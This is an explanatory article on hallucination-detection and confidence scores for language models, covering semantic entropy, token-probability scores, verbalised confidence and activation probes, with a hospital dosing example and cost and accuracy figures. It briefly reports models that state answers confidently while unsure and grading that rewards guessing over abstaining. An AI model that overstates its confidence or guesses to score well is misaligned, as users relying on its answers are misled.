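# Hallucination-detection confidence scores in user interfaces and high-risk systems: speed, cost and accuracy

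## What a hallucination-detection score measures and where it can be used

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes an answer by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Sometimes it produces a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or that the document supplied with the question does not support. A hallucination-detection score is a number that software computes for all or part of an answer, and it should be higher when a hallucination is more likely. Some systems instead report a confidence score, where higher means more likely correct. Both are meant to separate doubtful answers from sound ones before somebody relies on them. Readers can seldom do this from the wording, because a model writes about an invented dose or court case as fluently as a real one.

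OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) attributes hallucination partly to the way developers grade their models. Most tests count only right answers, so a model can earn points by guessing but not by abstaining, which means declining to answer because its confidence is too low. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday, for example, will be right about one time in 365, so on average it scores higher than a model that abstains. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone the older model looks slightly better, though it made almost three times as many errors.

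### What counts as a hallucination

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's AI assistant for the starting dose of a drug for a patient with weak kidneys, and the software gives the model the hospital's dosing sheet along with the question. The sheet lists 20 mg, but the model answers 40 mg. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) classifies an answer that contradicts the supplied text as a faithfulness hallucination, a category that also includes answers that ignore instructions or contradict themselves. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or invents something that does not exist.

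An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. If the sheet is out of date and the correct dose is now 10 mg, a model that copies 20 mg from it gives a wrong answer, and a check against the sheet will not detect the error.

Errors also differ in how consistent they are. OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of its researchers, and got three different wrong titles. It also got three different wrong dates for his birthday. Arbitrary guesses like these change when the question is repeated, and software can detect the change. But a model that learned an obsolete dose from its training text may answer 40 mg every time, so repeating the question will not expose the mistake.

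Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, make a related but different distinction. They reword the question, vary the instructions and change the settings that control how the model picks its words, to see whether any version produces the right answer. If one does, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If none does, and no answer expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. The changing birthdays in Kalai's example could be confabulations in this sense, since answers can vary without any of them being right. The researchers who introduced semantic entropy (a score taken from repeated answers) use "confabulation" differently, to mean an arbitrary guess.

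Kim and colleagues also do not count "I don't know", or an openly hedged guess, as a hallucination, because the reader can see that such an answer is uncertain. When they re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two language models, the detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. A trial that marks every "I don't know" as an error will therefore overstate how well a detector works, because it credits the detector for flagging answers that readers could already see were uncertain.

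### One answer's score and a model's rate

Developers and newspapers usually quote hallucination rates. A rate describes how a model did on a set of test questions, so a nurse cannot use it to tell whether a model's answer of 40 mg is wrong. Rates are also easy to misread.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience, which covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator:

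hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + unanswered)

On September 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy the firm had measured, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The hallucination rate covers only the 32.8% of questions that the model did not get right, so wrong answers made up about 24% of the whole test, which is still a lot for one of the strongest models on the market.

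Artificial Analysis launched a revised test in October without the questions that had become too easy. On this version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Argon therefore answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly. But it is not in the top three on the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and third place scored 46. Argon must therefore have got at most about half the questions right and left most of the others unanswered or only partly answered. On an earlier edition of the test, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model can achieve a rate that low by rarely giving an answer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, by contrast, abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it must answer from memory, and gives both more correct and more incorrect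 answers.

Rates from a developer's own tests need at least as much caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a factuality test built from conversations in which users had reported errors, and warns that error rates on it should be far higher than in ordinary use. Astra's launch announcement reported a figure from a separate "internal hallucination benchmark". Using archived copies of the page, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that this figure changed from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% in little more than a day. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" and omitted even the number of test items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which counts misleading claims that the model makes about its own abilities. The 4.2% seems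 to come from this evaluation, so it may not measure errors about the world.

People also mistake source citations for a detection score. A link shows the nurse where to look, but the model may have cited a real page that does not contain the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on HalluHard, a test with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-ups. On the research questions, web search cut the rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since superseded. The rate of claims that the cited source did not support was still 29.5%, down from 83.9% without search. A general disclaimer that AI can make mistakes appears under both right and wrong answers, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart.

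### Where the signal comes from

Detection scores can come from several kinds of evidence. Multi-sample checking runs the same question through the model several times and measures how much the answers disagree. Semantic entropy is a version of this that first groups the answers by meaning. Token-probability scores use the probabilities the model assigned to the words it generated, on the assumption that an improbable sequence indicates an unreliable answer. Verbalised confidence is the level of certainty the model outputs when prompted to rate its own answer, such as "90% sure". A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it generates text. A grounding check compares the answer with the supplied documents.

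The scores an operator can use depend on its access to the model. Kang and colleagues note that an operator who receives only text from a provider can still sample repeatedly or ask the model to rate itself. Token probabilities are available only if the provider releases them, and a probe generally requires running the model on one's own machines. The easiest signal to obtain is not always reliable. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which its Opus 5 model stated an answer confidently while unsure of it.

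Kang and colleagues also distinguish scores for a question from scores for an answer. If repeated samples give doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg, the spread shows that the model is unreliable on this question, but not which of those doses is wrong.

### One dose question, three uses

If the detector gives the nurse's 40 mg answer a score of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the hospital could show that score as a certainty indicator with the dose, perhaps a percentage, a "low confidence" label, a highlight over the number or a hedging phrase. The nurse still sees the answer and decides what to do with it. The indicator can prevent an error only if the nurse notices it, understands it and finds time to open the dosing sheet.

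The software could also act on the score before the nurse sees any dose. The hospital sets a threshold, such as 0.5, above which the system withholds the assistant's answer. The system then either sends the answer to the on-call pharmacist, which is called deferral, or abstains and tells the nurse that it cannot give a dose. Nurses don't have to interpret a score, but they have to wait whenever an answer is withheld, including when a correct answer scores 0.6.

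If the hospital only logs the scores, the nurse sees 40 mg and no warning, while the system stores the question, the answer, the score and the model version. A week later, a safety team reviews the highest-scoring answers, finds that many of them concern kidney patients, and corrects the way the assistant uses the dosing sheet. The correction comes too late for the first patient, but logging suits slow and expensive checks because nobody is waiting for the result. The team's verdicts also give the hospital the record of right and wrong answers it needs to choose a sensible threshold. A hospital can log every score and also act on the worst ones.

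### How to judge a detector

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers about drug doses, 50 of them wrong, and a detector flags 40 of the wrong answers and 95 of the right ones. It has caught 80% of the errors, but it has also flagged 10% of the right answers, which are false alarms. A pharmacist who checks the flagged answers has 135 to review, 95 of them right, and the ten wrong doses that weren't flagged reach the ward. A lower threshold would catch some of those ten but cause more false alarms.

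These counts change with the threshold, so researchers often report a measure that doesn't depend on one, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC of 0.8 means the detector ranks four out of five such pairs correctly.

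AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks right answers above wrong ones. A detector is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, so that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. A detector that gave every right answer 51% confidence and every wrong one 50% would have an AUROC of 1, but its percentages would be useless. In the example above, a detector that gave all 1,000 answers 95% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, since 950 of them are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Good ranking can be enough for a safety team that works down a sorted log from the top, but a nurse who reads a percentage on a screen also needs calibration.

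### What checking costs

Latency is the time that a user or system waits for a result. Cost per query is what the operator pays for the answer and any checks on it. OpenAI charges developers $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. If the nurse's question and the dosing sheet come to 1,000 tokens and the reply to 200, the answer costs two cents, one for input and one for output. Generating ten more samples at the same rates raises the total to 22 cents. A hospital group with 10,000 such questions a day would pay $2,200 a day instead of $200, before any discount for reusing the same input.

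Running the samples one after another multiplies the wait, while running them in parallel adds the time of the slowest sample and of the comparison that follows. OpenAI also offers a fast mode for Astra that runs up to twice as fast at twice the price.

Spending more on extra samples often improves accuracy. Kang and colleagues note that scores drawn from several samples tend to be more reliable than scores drawn from one, and that they become steadier as the number of samples rises. Extra samples help much less when the model repeats an error. If all eleven answers give the same wrong dose of 40 mg, their agreement produces a low detection score, and the hospital has paid 22 cents for false reassurance. Comparing a single answer with the dosing sheet could have caught the mistake for less, provided that the sheet was right.

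## Multi-sample checking and its computational cost

The crudest form of multi-sample checking counts how many of the repeated answers match the first one word for word. This works for a number or a multiple-choice letter but works poorly for sentences, because it counts "Start at 20 mg" and "The starting dose is 20 mg" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing meanings instead of words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) gave the method its standard form in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a *Nature* study that built on an earlier paper by three of the same researchers.

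### Semantic entropy step by step

The software first samples M answers to one prompt. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. They also sampled one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which stays close to the model's most likely reply, and graded that answer as right or wrong.

The software then sorts the samples into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither can be true while the other is false. Entailment must hold in both directions because "20 mg once a day" entails "20 mg", but "20 mg" doesn't specify how often to take it. To reduce the number of comparisons, the software compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. A general language model or a small classifier trained to recognise entailment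 can make the comparison. The input must include the question, because "Paris" on its own doesn't assert anything.

Each group then gets a probability, p. If the provider releases token probabilities, the software works out a probability for each answer, adds up those in the same group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. (It first averages over the length of each answer, because a long sentence would otherwise look improbable merely for being long.) Without token probabilities, p is simply the share of the samples that fall in the group, which Farquhar and colleagues call the discrete version. The last step turns the groups into a single number:

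H = −Σ p log p

Suppose the nurse's question about a starting dose brings back ten answers, of which seven mean 20 mg, two mean 40 mg and one means 10 mg. The group probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With natural logarithms,

H = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

H would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed. Entropy computed over exact wordings would also be 2.30 if no two answers were worded identically, even though seven of them agree on the dose.

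Entropy tends to rise when there are more rival answers and when the leading answer has less support. The seven-two-one split has an entropy of 0.80, while an even split between two doses has only 0.69, even though its leading answers each have half the support rather than seven-tenths. The 0.80 is not the probability that the dose is wrong, and it is the same whether the screen shows 20 mg or 40 mg.

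### The *Nature* experiments

Farquhar and colleagues ran the main test on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They drew 400 test questions from each of five public datasets, covering trivia, Wikipedia facts, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Some datasets include passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld them because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. The results therefore concern answers from memory, which differ from those a nurse would get from an assistant that has the dosing sheet.

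Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and measures the probability it gives to the main one being true, reached 0.698. A probe trained on the model's final hidden state reached 0.687, and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Unlike P(True) and the probe, semantic entropy needed no labelled examples. Its discrete version performed about as well as the full one, so an operator who receives only text from a provider can use it with little loss of accuracy.

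Farquhar and colleagues counted every wrong answer, including errors that the model repeats each time, so they treat 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors. This doesn't help an operator who needs to catch both arbitrary and repeated errors, because the method won't catch consistent mistakes, as Farquhar acknowledged in a University of Oxford announcement (2024).

Longer answers take more steps to check because they contain many claims. A second biography of the same person may cover family where the first covered career, so comparing whole biographies shows only that the model varied its subject matter. The researchers had GPT-4 write about 21 little-documented people and extracted 150 factual claims, about seven per person. For each claim, software wrote questions that the claim would answer, collected three fresh answers to each question, and computed semantic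 entropy over those answers and the original claim. The method beat both P(True) and asking the model whether the claim was true, although P(True) was slightly ahead once the system discarded the most doubtful 20% of claims. Even with one question per claim, checking a seven-claim biography takes 21 extra answers.

The grouping step also makes mistakes. When researchers asked one model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998, so the software put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. The software can also group answers that should be separate. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a post by the research group behind the study, describes a case where the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about encephalitis, where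 the difference mattered. In a hospital, a grouping model that merged "20 mg" with "20 mg twice daily" would hide a disagreement that the check is meant to catch. OATML recommends inspecting real examples before using the method in production.

### Simpler consistency scores

Semantic entropy is one of several ways to measure agreement between answers. CVS Health, an American pharmacy and insurance company, publishes uqlm, an open-source Python package that offers a range of them. The package generates an original answer and further candidate answers, compares them, and returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, *UQLM*, 2026).

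The exact match rate is the share of candidates identical to the original. Non-contradiction probability is more forgiving: a small classifier estimates how likely each candidate is to contradict the original, and the score is one minus the average. Under this rule a vague candidate such as "check the dosing sheet" does no harm to the score, because it contradicts nothing, whereas semantic entropy would put it in a group of its own. Cosine similarity converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how closely the lists align. The package also includes discrete semantic entropy, turned round and rescaled:

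confidence = 1 − H ÷ log(number of answers)

For the ten dose answers this gives 1 − 0.80 ÷ 2.30, or 0.65. The exact match rate depends on which answer is the original, which makes it more useful to a nurse looking at one particular dose. If the original is one of the seven answers that mean 20 mg, and all seven use identical words, six of the nine candidates match it and the score is 0.67. If the original is the only 10 mg answer, the score is 0.

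The package's companion paper, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025), tested the scores on 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, with 15 candidate answers per question. The models were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both long superseded. On one set of open questions, 28% of Gemini's answers were correct overall, compared with 63% of those that the best consistency score rated above 0.6. That is a large gain, but more than a third of the answers above the threshold were still wrong. On arithmetic problems, rescaled semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.88, while asking a language model to judge the answer reached at best 0.51. Among the consistency scores, the two built on the entailment classifier (semantic entropy and non-contradiction) usually performed best, but the ranking of the others varied by benchmark.

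Bouchard and Chauhan chose 15 samples to make their comparison robust and noted that fewer would do in practice. The default in CVS Health's *Long-Text Uncertainty Quantification*, part of the package's documentation, is five, which OATML calls "plenty". *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested different numbers of samples for scores on individual sentences and claims. AUROC generally rose with more samples, but the first few gave most of the benefit. Where a score's AUROC was near 0.5 to begin with, extra samples added almost nothing. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tried between 3 and 20 samples and found that more did not reliably help, as the effect varied with the dataset and the method. An operator whose detector performs poorly on the operator's own questions should therefore change the detector before adding samples.

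### Where the money and the time go

The bill for a multi-sample check has three parts: processing the prompt, generating the extra answers and comparing them.

If output tokens are priced at five times input tokens, a 2,000-token prompt with a 300-token answer costs the equivalent of 3,500 input tokens: 2,000 for the prompt and 1,500 for the answer. With ten extra samples, there are eleven answers to generate. If the software resends the prompt for each one, the total is 11 × 3,500 = 38,500, or 11 times the cost of a single reply. If the provider processes the prompt once and draws all eleven answers from it, the total is 2,000 + 11 × 1,500 = 18,500, or about 5.3 times the cost of a single reply.

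Sharing the prompt helps much less with a reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens of working before it answers. If each output token counts as five input tokens, a plain reply with a 2,000-token prompt and 5,000 output tokens uses the equivalent of 2,000 + 25,000 = 27,000 input tokens. Eleven answers from a shared prompt use 277,000, about 10.3 times as much. OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra have the same five-to-one ratio, so these totals convert directly into money.

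| Output per answer | One answer | Eleven answers, prompt resent | Eleven answers, prompt processed once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 3.5 cents | 38.5 cents (11×) | 18.5 cents (5.3×) |
| 5,000 tokens | 27 cents | $2.97 (11×) | $2.77 (10.3×) |

For a hospital group with 10,000 questions a day, checking every short answer would raise the daily bill from $350 to at least $1,850. For answers that use long reasoning, the bill would rise from $2,700 to $27,700.

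These totals exclude the cost of comparing the samples. If all ten samples agree, the software makes nine comparisons, each in both directions, so it calls the entailment model 18 times. If no two agree, it compares all 45 pairs. If each call contains two 300-token answers and 100 tokens of question and instructions, using Astra itself for the comparisons would add about 13 cents in the first case and at least 32 cents in the second, which is more than the eleven answers cost with a shared prompt. A small dedicated classifier avoids most of this cost. Farquhar and colleagues tried one with only 1.5 billion parameters, but settled on GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

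OATML estimated that the whole procedure takes roughly ten times the compute of a plain answer. It assumed about five samples, so the comparisons must account for a good part of that. The group judged the added reliability often worth "the extra pennies per query", and the University of Oxford quoted the senior author, Yarin Gal, calling the computation "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. That is still a fair description for short answers, but less so when a single checked answer costs $2.77. OATML also compared the expense to having a model reason at length before answering, but an operator whose model already does so pays for the checking on top of the reasoning.

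Sampling answers in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't lower the cost, because the model still generates the same number of tokens. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes three seconds and eleven in a row take 33. Eleven in parallel take little more than three, plus the time to compare them. If each answer needs 5,000 tokens of reasoning, even a perfectly parallel check takes 50 seconds. Parallel sampling also can't remove the delay from the comparisons, which can't finish until the last answer has arrived. For applications that need a fast response, Bouchard and Chauhan advise against scores that rely on an entailment classifier, although these tended to do best in their tests.

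### Stopping early on easy questions

If the software draws a fixed number of samples for every question, it uses as much computation on the capital of France as on an obscure drug interaction. With adaptive sampling, it draws answers only until its estimate of the entropy is good enough.

Small samples give poor estimates of entropy. With two answers, the discrete version can produce only two values, 0 if they agree and 0.69 if they don't. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, Spotify, 2025) proposes a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior belief and revises it with each new answer. The software uses 200 training questions to learn a prior for how many different meanings the answers to a question are likely to have. Token probabilities tighten the estimate further. If the first answer has a probability of 0.95, all the other meanings together can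 have at most 0.05, so the entropy must be low and one sample may be enough. After each answer, the software computes the variance of its estimate, which measures the remaining uncertainty, and stops sampling once the variance falls below a preset limit.

This method needs only 53% of the samples that Farquhar and colleagues' method needs for the same AUROC, according to the published version of the paper (59% in an earlier version). Part of the saving comes from the better estimate rather than from stopping early. With a fixed budget of two samples per question, Ciosek and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.737 on trivia questions with Llama 2, about what the discrete version achieved with five samples (0.734). In the cost example above, going from ten extra samples to five would cut the price of a checked short answer from 18.5 cents to 11.

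In *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) present a faster way to find disagreement between sampled answers. Ordinary sampling may return the same meaning repeatedly, so their software identifies the tokens that matter most to an answer's meaning, replaces one with a likely alternative, and lets the model continue from there. It then gives the altered answers less weight to correct for the forced change. They report needing about half as many samples as existing methods when the sampling budget is low. Their results table supports this. Across three models and four datasets, their method reached an average AUROC of 0.80 with two samples per question, while plain semantic entropy needed five.

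The test used by Sun and colleagues favours sampling methods in general. They had the model answer each question three times and counted a hallucination if any answer was wrong. This is more likely to happen when the model's answers vary, so the label partly measures disagreement. The AUROC values they report are therefore probably higher than an operator would see when grading only the one answer a user receives. Comparisons between sampling methods are less affected, because all the methods were tested against the same labels.

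How much computation an operator saves depends on what its users ask. With an average budget of five samples, many questions about a supplied passage needed only one or two, while most questions from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which OpenAI compared its models, used nearly the full allowance. A hospital whose assistant receives mainly hard questions would therefore save little. Both methods require access to the model's token probabilities, and Sun and colleagues' method also requires the ability to restart the model from an altered answer.

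Adaptive sampling loses some of the speed of parallel requests, because the decision to draw another answer depends on the previous ones. If each answer takes three seconds, ten in parallel arrive in little more than three seconds, while four in sequence take twelve. Sending requests in small batches is a reasonable compromise when a user is waiting. The delay doesn't matter for overnight checks of logged answers, so an operator can draw answers one at a time and save the most computation.

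Some systems already sample several answers and return the most common one. In *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, Huang, Ma and Zhou give a rule for when to stop sampling, and prove that tracking the counts of the two most frequent answers is enough in the long run. Since these systems already have the samples, the only extra computation a consistency score requires is comparing them.

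### Newer models and cheaper rivals

Sampling several answers justifies the extra compute only if it is clearly more accurate than scores that need one answer. It was in 2024, but Ciosek and colleagues' results suggest that the gap depends on the model. They compared semantic entropy with the log-likelihood of the answer, a token-probability score that takes almost no extra compute. On Llama 2, discrete semantic entropy with five samples beat the log-likelihood by between 0.13 and 0.22 AUROC on all four datasets. On Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from 2025, the advantage was still 0.22 on arithmetic but only 0.07 on Google searches and about 0.02 on each of the other two. With two samples, semantic entropy did worse than the log-likelihood on three of the four datasets. Giving both methods equal compute could only have widened those losses, since the log-likelihood already used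 less.

P(True) improved too, from an AUROC of 0.46 with Llama 2 on the Google searches to 0.73 with Mistral. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed that P(True) improved with model size and expected it to become more competitive.

*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that runs detectors on tasks from trivia to programming, suggests something similar for the open model Qwen3-8B. Perplexity, another measure of how improbable a single answer's words are, averaged 0.648, while the family of detectors it belongs to, which includes semantic entropy, averaged 0.646.

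The weakest results for semantic entropy come from the most capable model in these tests. On GPT-5.4, *From Tokens to Semantics* reports AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.63 for the standard method across six datasets, and on three of them it was no better than guessing. Two other formulas based on the same groups gave an identical 0.481 on one dataset. That would happen if nearly all the samples fell into a single group, leaving almost no variation for the formulas to measure. A more capable model may contradict itself less often, so that more of its remaining errors are consistent across samples. A variant that also uses degrees of similarity between answers did much better on financial summaries, scoring 0.72 against 0.49. TopK, a score that seems to draw on token probabilities, reached 0.73 on one set of finance questions where semantic entropy got 0.50, but only 0.56 on the summaries.

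An operator choosing a detector now can't assume the 0.79 from 2024 still applies. It would have to sample a few hundred of its own questions, grade the answers, and check whether disagreement between answers still predicts error on the model it uses. At Astra's prices, generating eleven short answers to each of 300 questions costs about $56 with a shared prompt, far less than one day of checking every answer in the hospital example.

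## Faster checks that need one answer or one pass

While writing an answer, a model computes a probability for every token and thousands of internal activations. Software with access to these numbers can turn them into a detection score without generating another answer. An operator without that access can prompt the model to rate its own answer, or have a second, smaller model compare the answer with the source documents.

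### Token probabilities

The most common token-probability score averages how improbable the model's chosen tokens were. In much the same notation as Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, it is

U = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t and T is the number of tokens in the answer. Perplexity is e raised to the power U, so it ranks answers in the same order.

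Suppose the nurse's assistant writes "Start at 40 mg" as four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.3 and 0.99. U is 0.34, and nearly all of it comes from the dose. If the model adds 16 tokens of routine advice, each with a probability of 0.95, U falls to 0.11, even though the dose is just as uncertain as before. Scoring only the dose avoids this, but the software then has to identify the dose token. A token can also have a low probability only because the model had several equally good ways to phrase the same thing.

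The score adds almost no waiting time, since the model computes the probabilities anyway. Its accuracy depends heavily on the length of the answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar score called token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidate tokens at each position. On short trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for semantic entropy. Its AUROC was only 0.74 on long answers full of names and dates, and 0.67 on long medical answers.

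### Asking the model how sure it is

Verbalised confidence works with any chatbot. The operator can ask for a confidence number in the same reply as the dose, or in a second request. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, ten extra tokens in the same reply cost 0.05 cents. A second request includes the 1,000-token question and dosing sheet, the 200-token answer and 50 tokens of instructions. It costs about 1.3 cents, on top of two cents for the original answer, and the nurse has to wait for a second reply. If the model reasons at length before it gives a number, the cost and the wait grow.

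A model's stated confidence is itself generated text and need not match the model's internal uncertainty. An experiment in *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) suggests how much a direct question can miss. The researchers gave four open models documents, a question and another model's finished answer. They asked each model whether any part of the answer was unsupported, and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the score. AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.73, so one of the four did worse than guessing. The smallest model hardly ever answered "Yes". A trained probe applied to the same four models' internal activations scored between 0.88 and 0.89 on the same answers.

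Part of that gap comes from training. The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 labelled answers but asked the question with a single untuned prompt, and they treat the prompt's results as a lower bound. The models were also judging answers they had not written, and the score was a probability rather than a stated percentage. Even so, the smallest gap across the four models was 0.17, which is a lot to close by rewording the question.

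### Probes on the model that wrote the answer

The simplest kind of probe is a weighted sum:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the network, w and b are weights learned from examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The calculation takes well under a millisecond. Preparing the training examples takes most of the work, because somebody normally has to grade thousands of answers as right or wrong.

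*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a probe that can be trained without graded answers and replaces sampling when in use. For each training question, the model writes one answer, and the software stores the activations at a chosen layer and token. The software then samples ten more answers, computes their semantic entropy, and labels the question "high" or "low" using a cut-off that splits the entropies into two compact groups. The probe learns to predict this label from the stored activations. Once trained, it needs only the activations from a single answer, so the ten extra samples take up computing time during training but not while a nurse is waiting.

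The probes predicted the high and low labels with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse when applied to the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. A hospital could use that version to send a doubtful question straight to the pharmacist.

The researchers tested whether a probe detected uncertainty rather than a quirk of the questions by adding passages that contained the answers to trivia questions. With the passages, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores also fell, although it had never been trained on questions with passages.

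Predicting semantic entropy is easier than predicting errors. Probes trained to predict semantic entropy detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on graded answers when the questions were similar to their training data, and did better on unfamiliar datasets, by an average of 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC. They were less accurate than semantic entropy computed from sampled answers. Like semantic entropy, they probably also miss errors that the model makes consistently. For a model like GPT-5.4, on which the standard semantic entropy score was sometimes no better than guessing, such a probe doesn't seem worth training.

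Probes trained on labelled errors may not carry over to new tasks. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes on three tasks that involve a source document. The probes generalised poorly from one task to another, and from errors inserted by hand to errors the model made itself. A hospital would therefore want to train its probe on real mistakes from its own assistant.

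### Flagging invented names while the text streams

Kossen and colleagues tested answers no longer than one sentence. Obeso and colleagues studied answers of several paragraphs, where one score for the whole text would do little to show a reader which name or date to check. Their probe scores each token in the same forward pass that generates it, so it adds negligible delay and the interface can highlight an invented citation as it appears.

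To get training data, they had open models write long answers to prompts about people, research, court cases and other topics. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the names, dates and citations and labelled each as supported or not. The training set, which also included short trivia answers, came to about 25,000 samples. They trained a plain linear probe and a stronger version with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers. On Llama 3.3 70B the AUROCs were:

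| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The training data did not include the medical and mathematical questions, so the probes had learned something broader than their training topics. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, however, token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy was marginally ahead of the probe on mathematics. Semantic entropy was also at a disadvantage on the long answers because it was designed for short ones and the researchers had to adapt it.

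A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real entities, the best probe caught 72% of the invented ones in long factual answers. If an answer contained 50 names, dates and citations, five of them invented, the probe would flag three or four of the invented ones and four or five of the real ones, so more than half of the flags would be false alarms. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for production use. They also tried stopping the model as soon as any token scored too high, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also blocked about half of the correct answers.

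The labels contain errors, which limits what an operator can learn from these figures. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels in 84% of 50 cases. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. It also counted an entity as hallucinated if the search found too little information, so an obscure but genuine citation could be labelled as invented in both the training and the test data. The method also targets entities, so the probe may miss an error when an answer pairs a real drug with a real but wrong dose, because neither is made up.

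The linear probe does not change the model's output, but LoRA adapters do. With a penalty for changing the output, the 8B model's general performance barely changed and the probe still reached 0.89 on long factual answers.

Probes save the most computation over sampling on long answers, where a multi-sample check has to draw fresh answers for each claim. Han, Band and colleagues (2025) reported in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* that their probes performed about as well as multi-sample methods with up to 100 times fewer operations. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) extended streaming detection to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Their score accumulates over the reasoning steps because they think an early mistake can spread to later ones.

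### A second model that reads the answer

The hospital can't use any of these probes in that form on a rented model, because it can't read the model's activations. Rathmayr and colleagues' Grounding Probe checks grounding using activations from a separate open model, the observer, which reads the finished answer.

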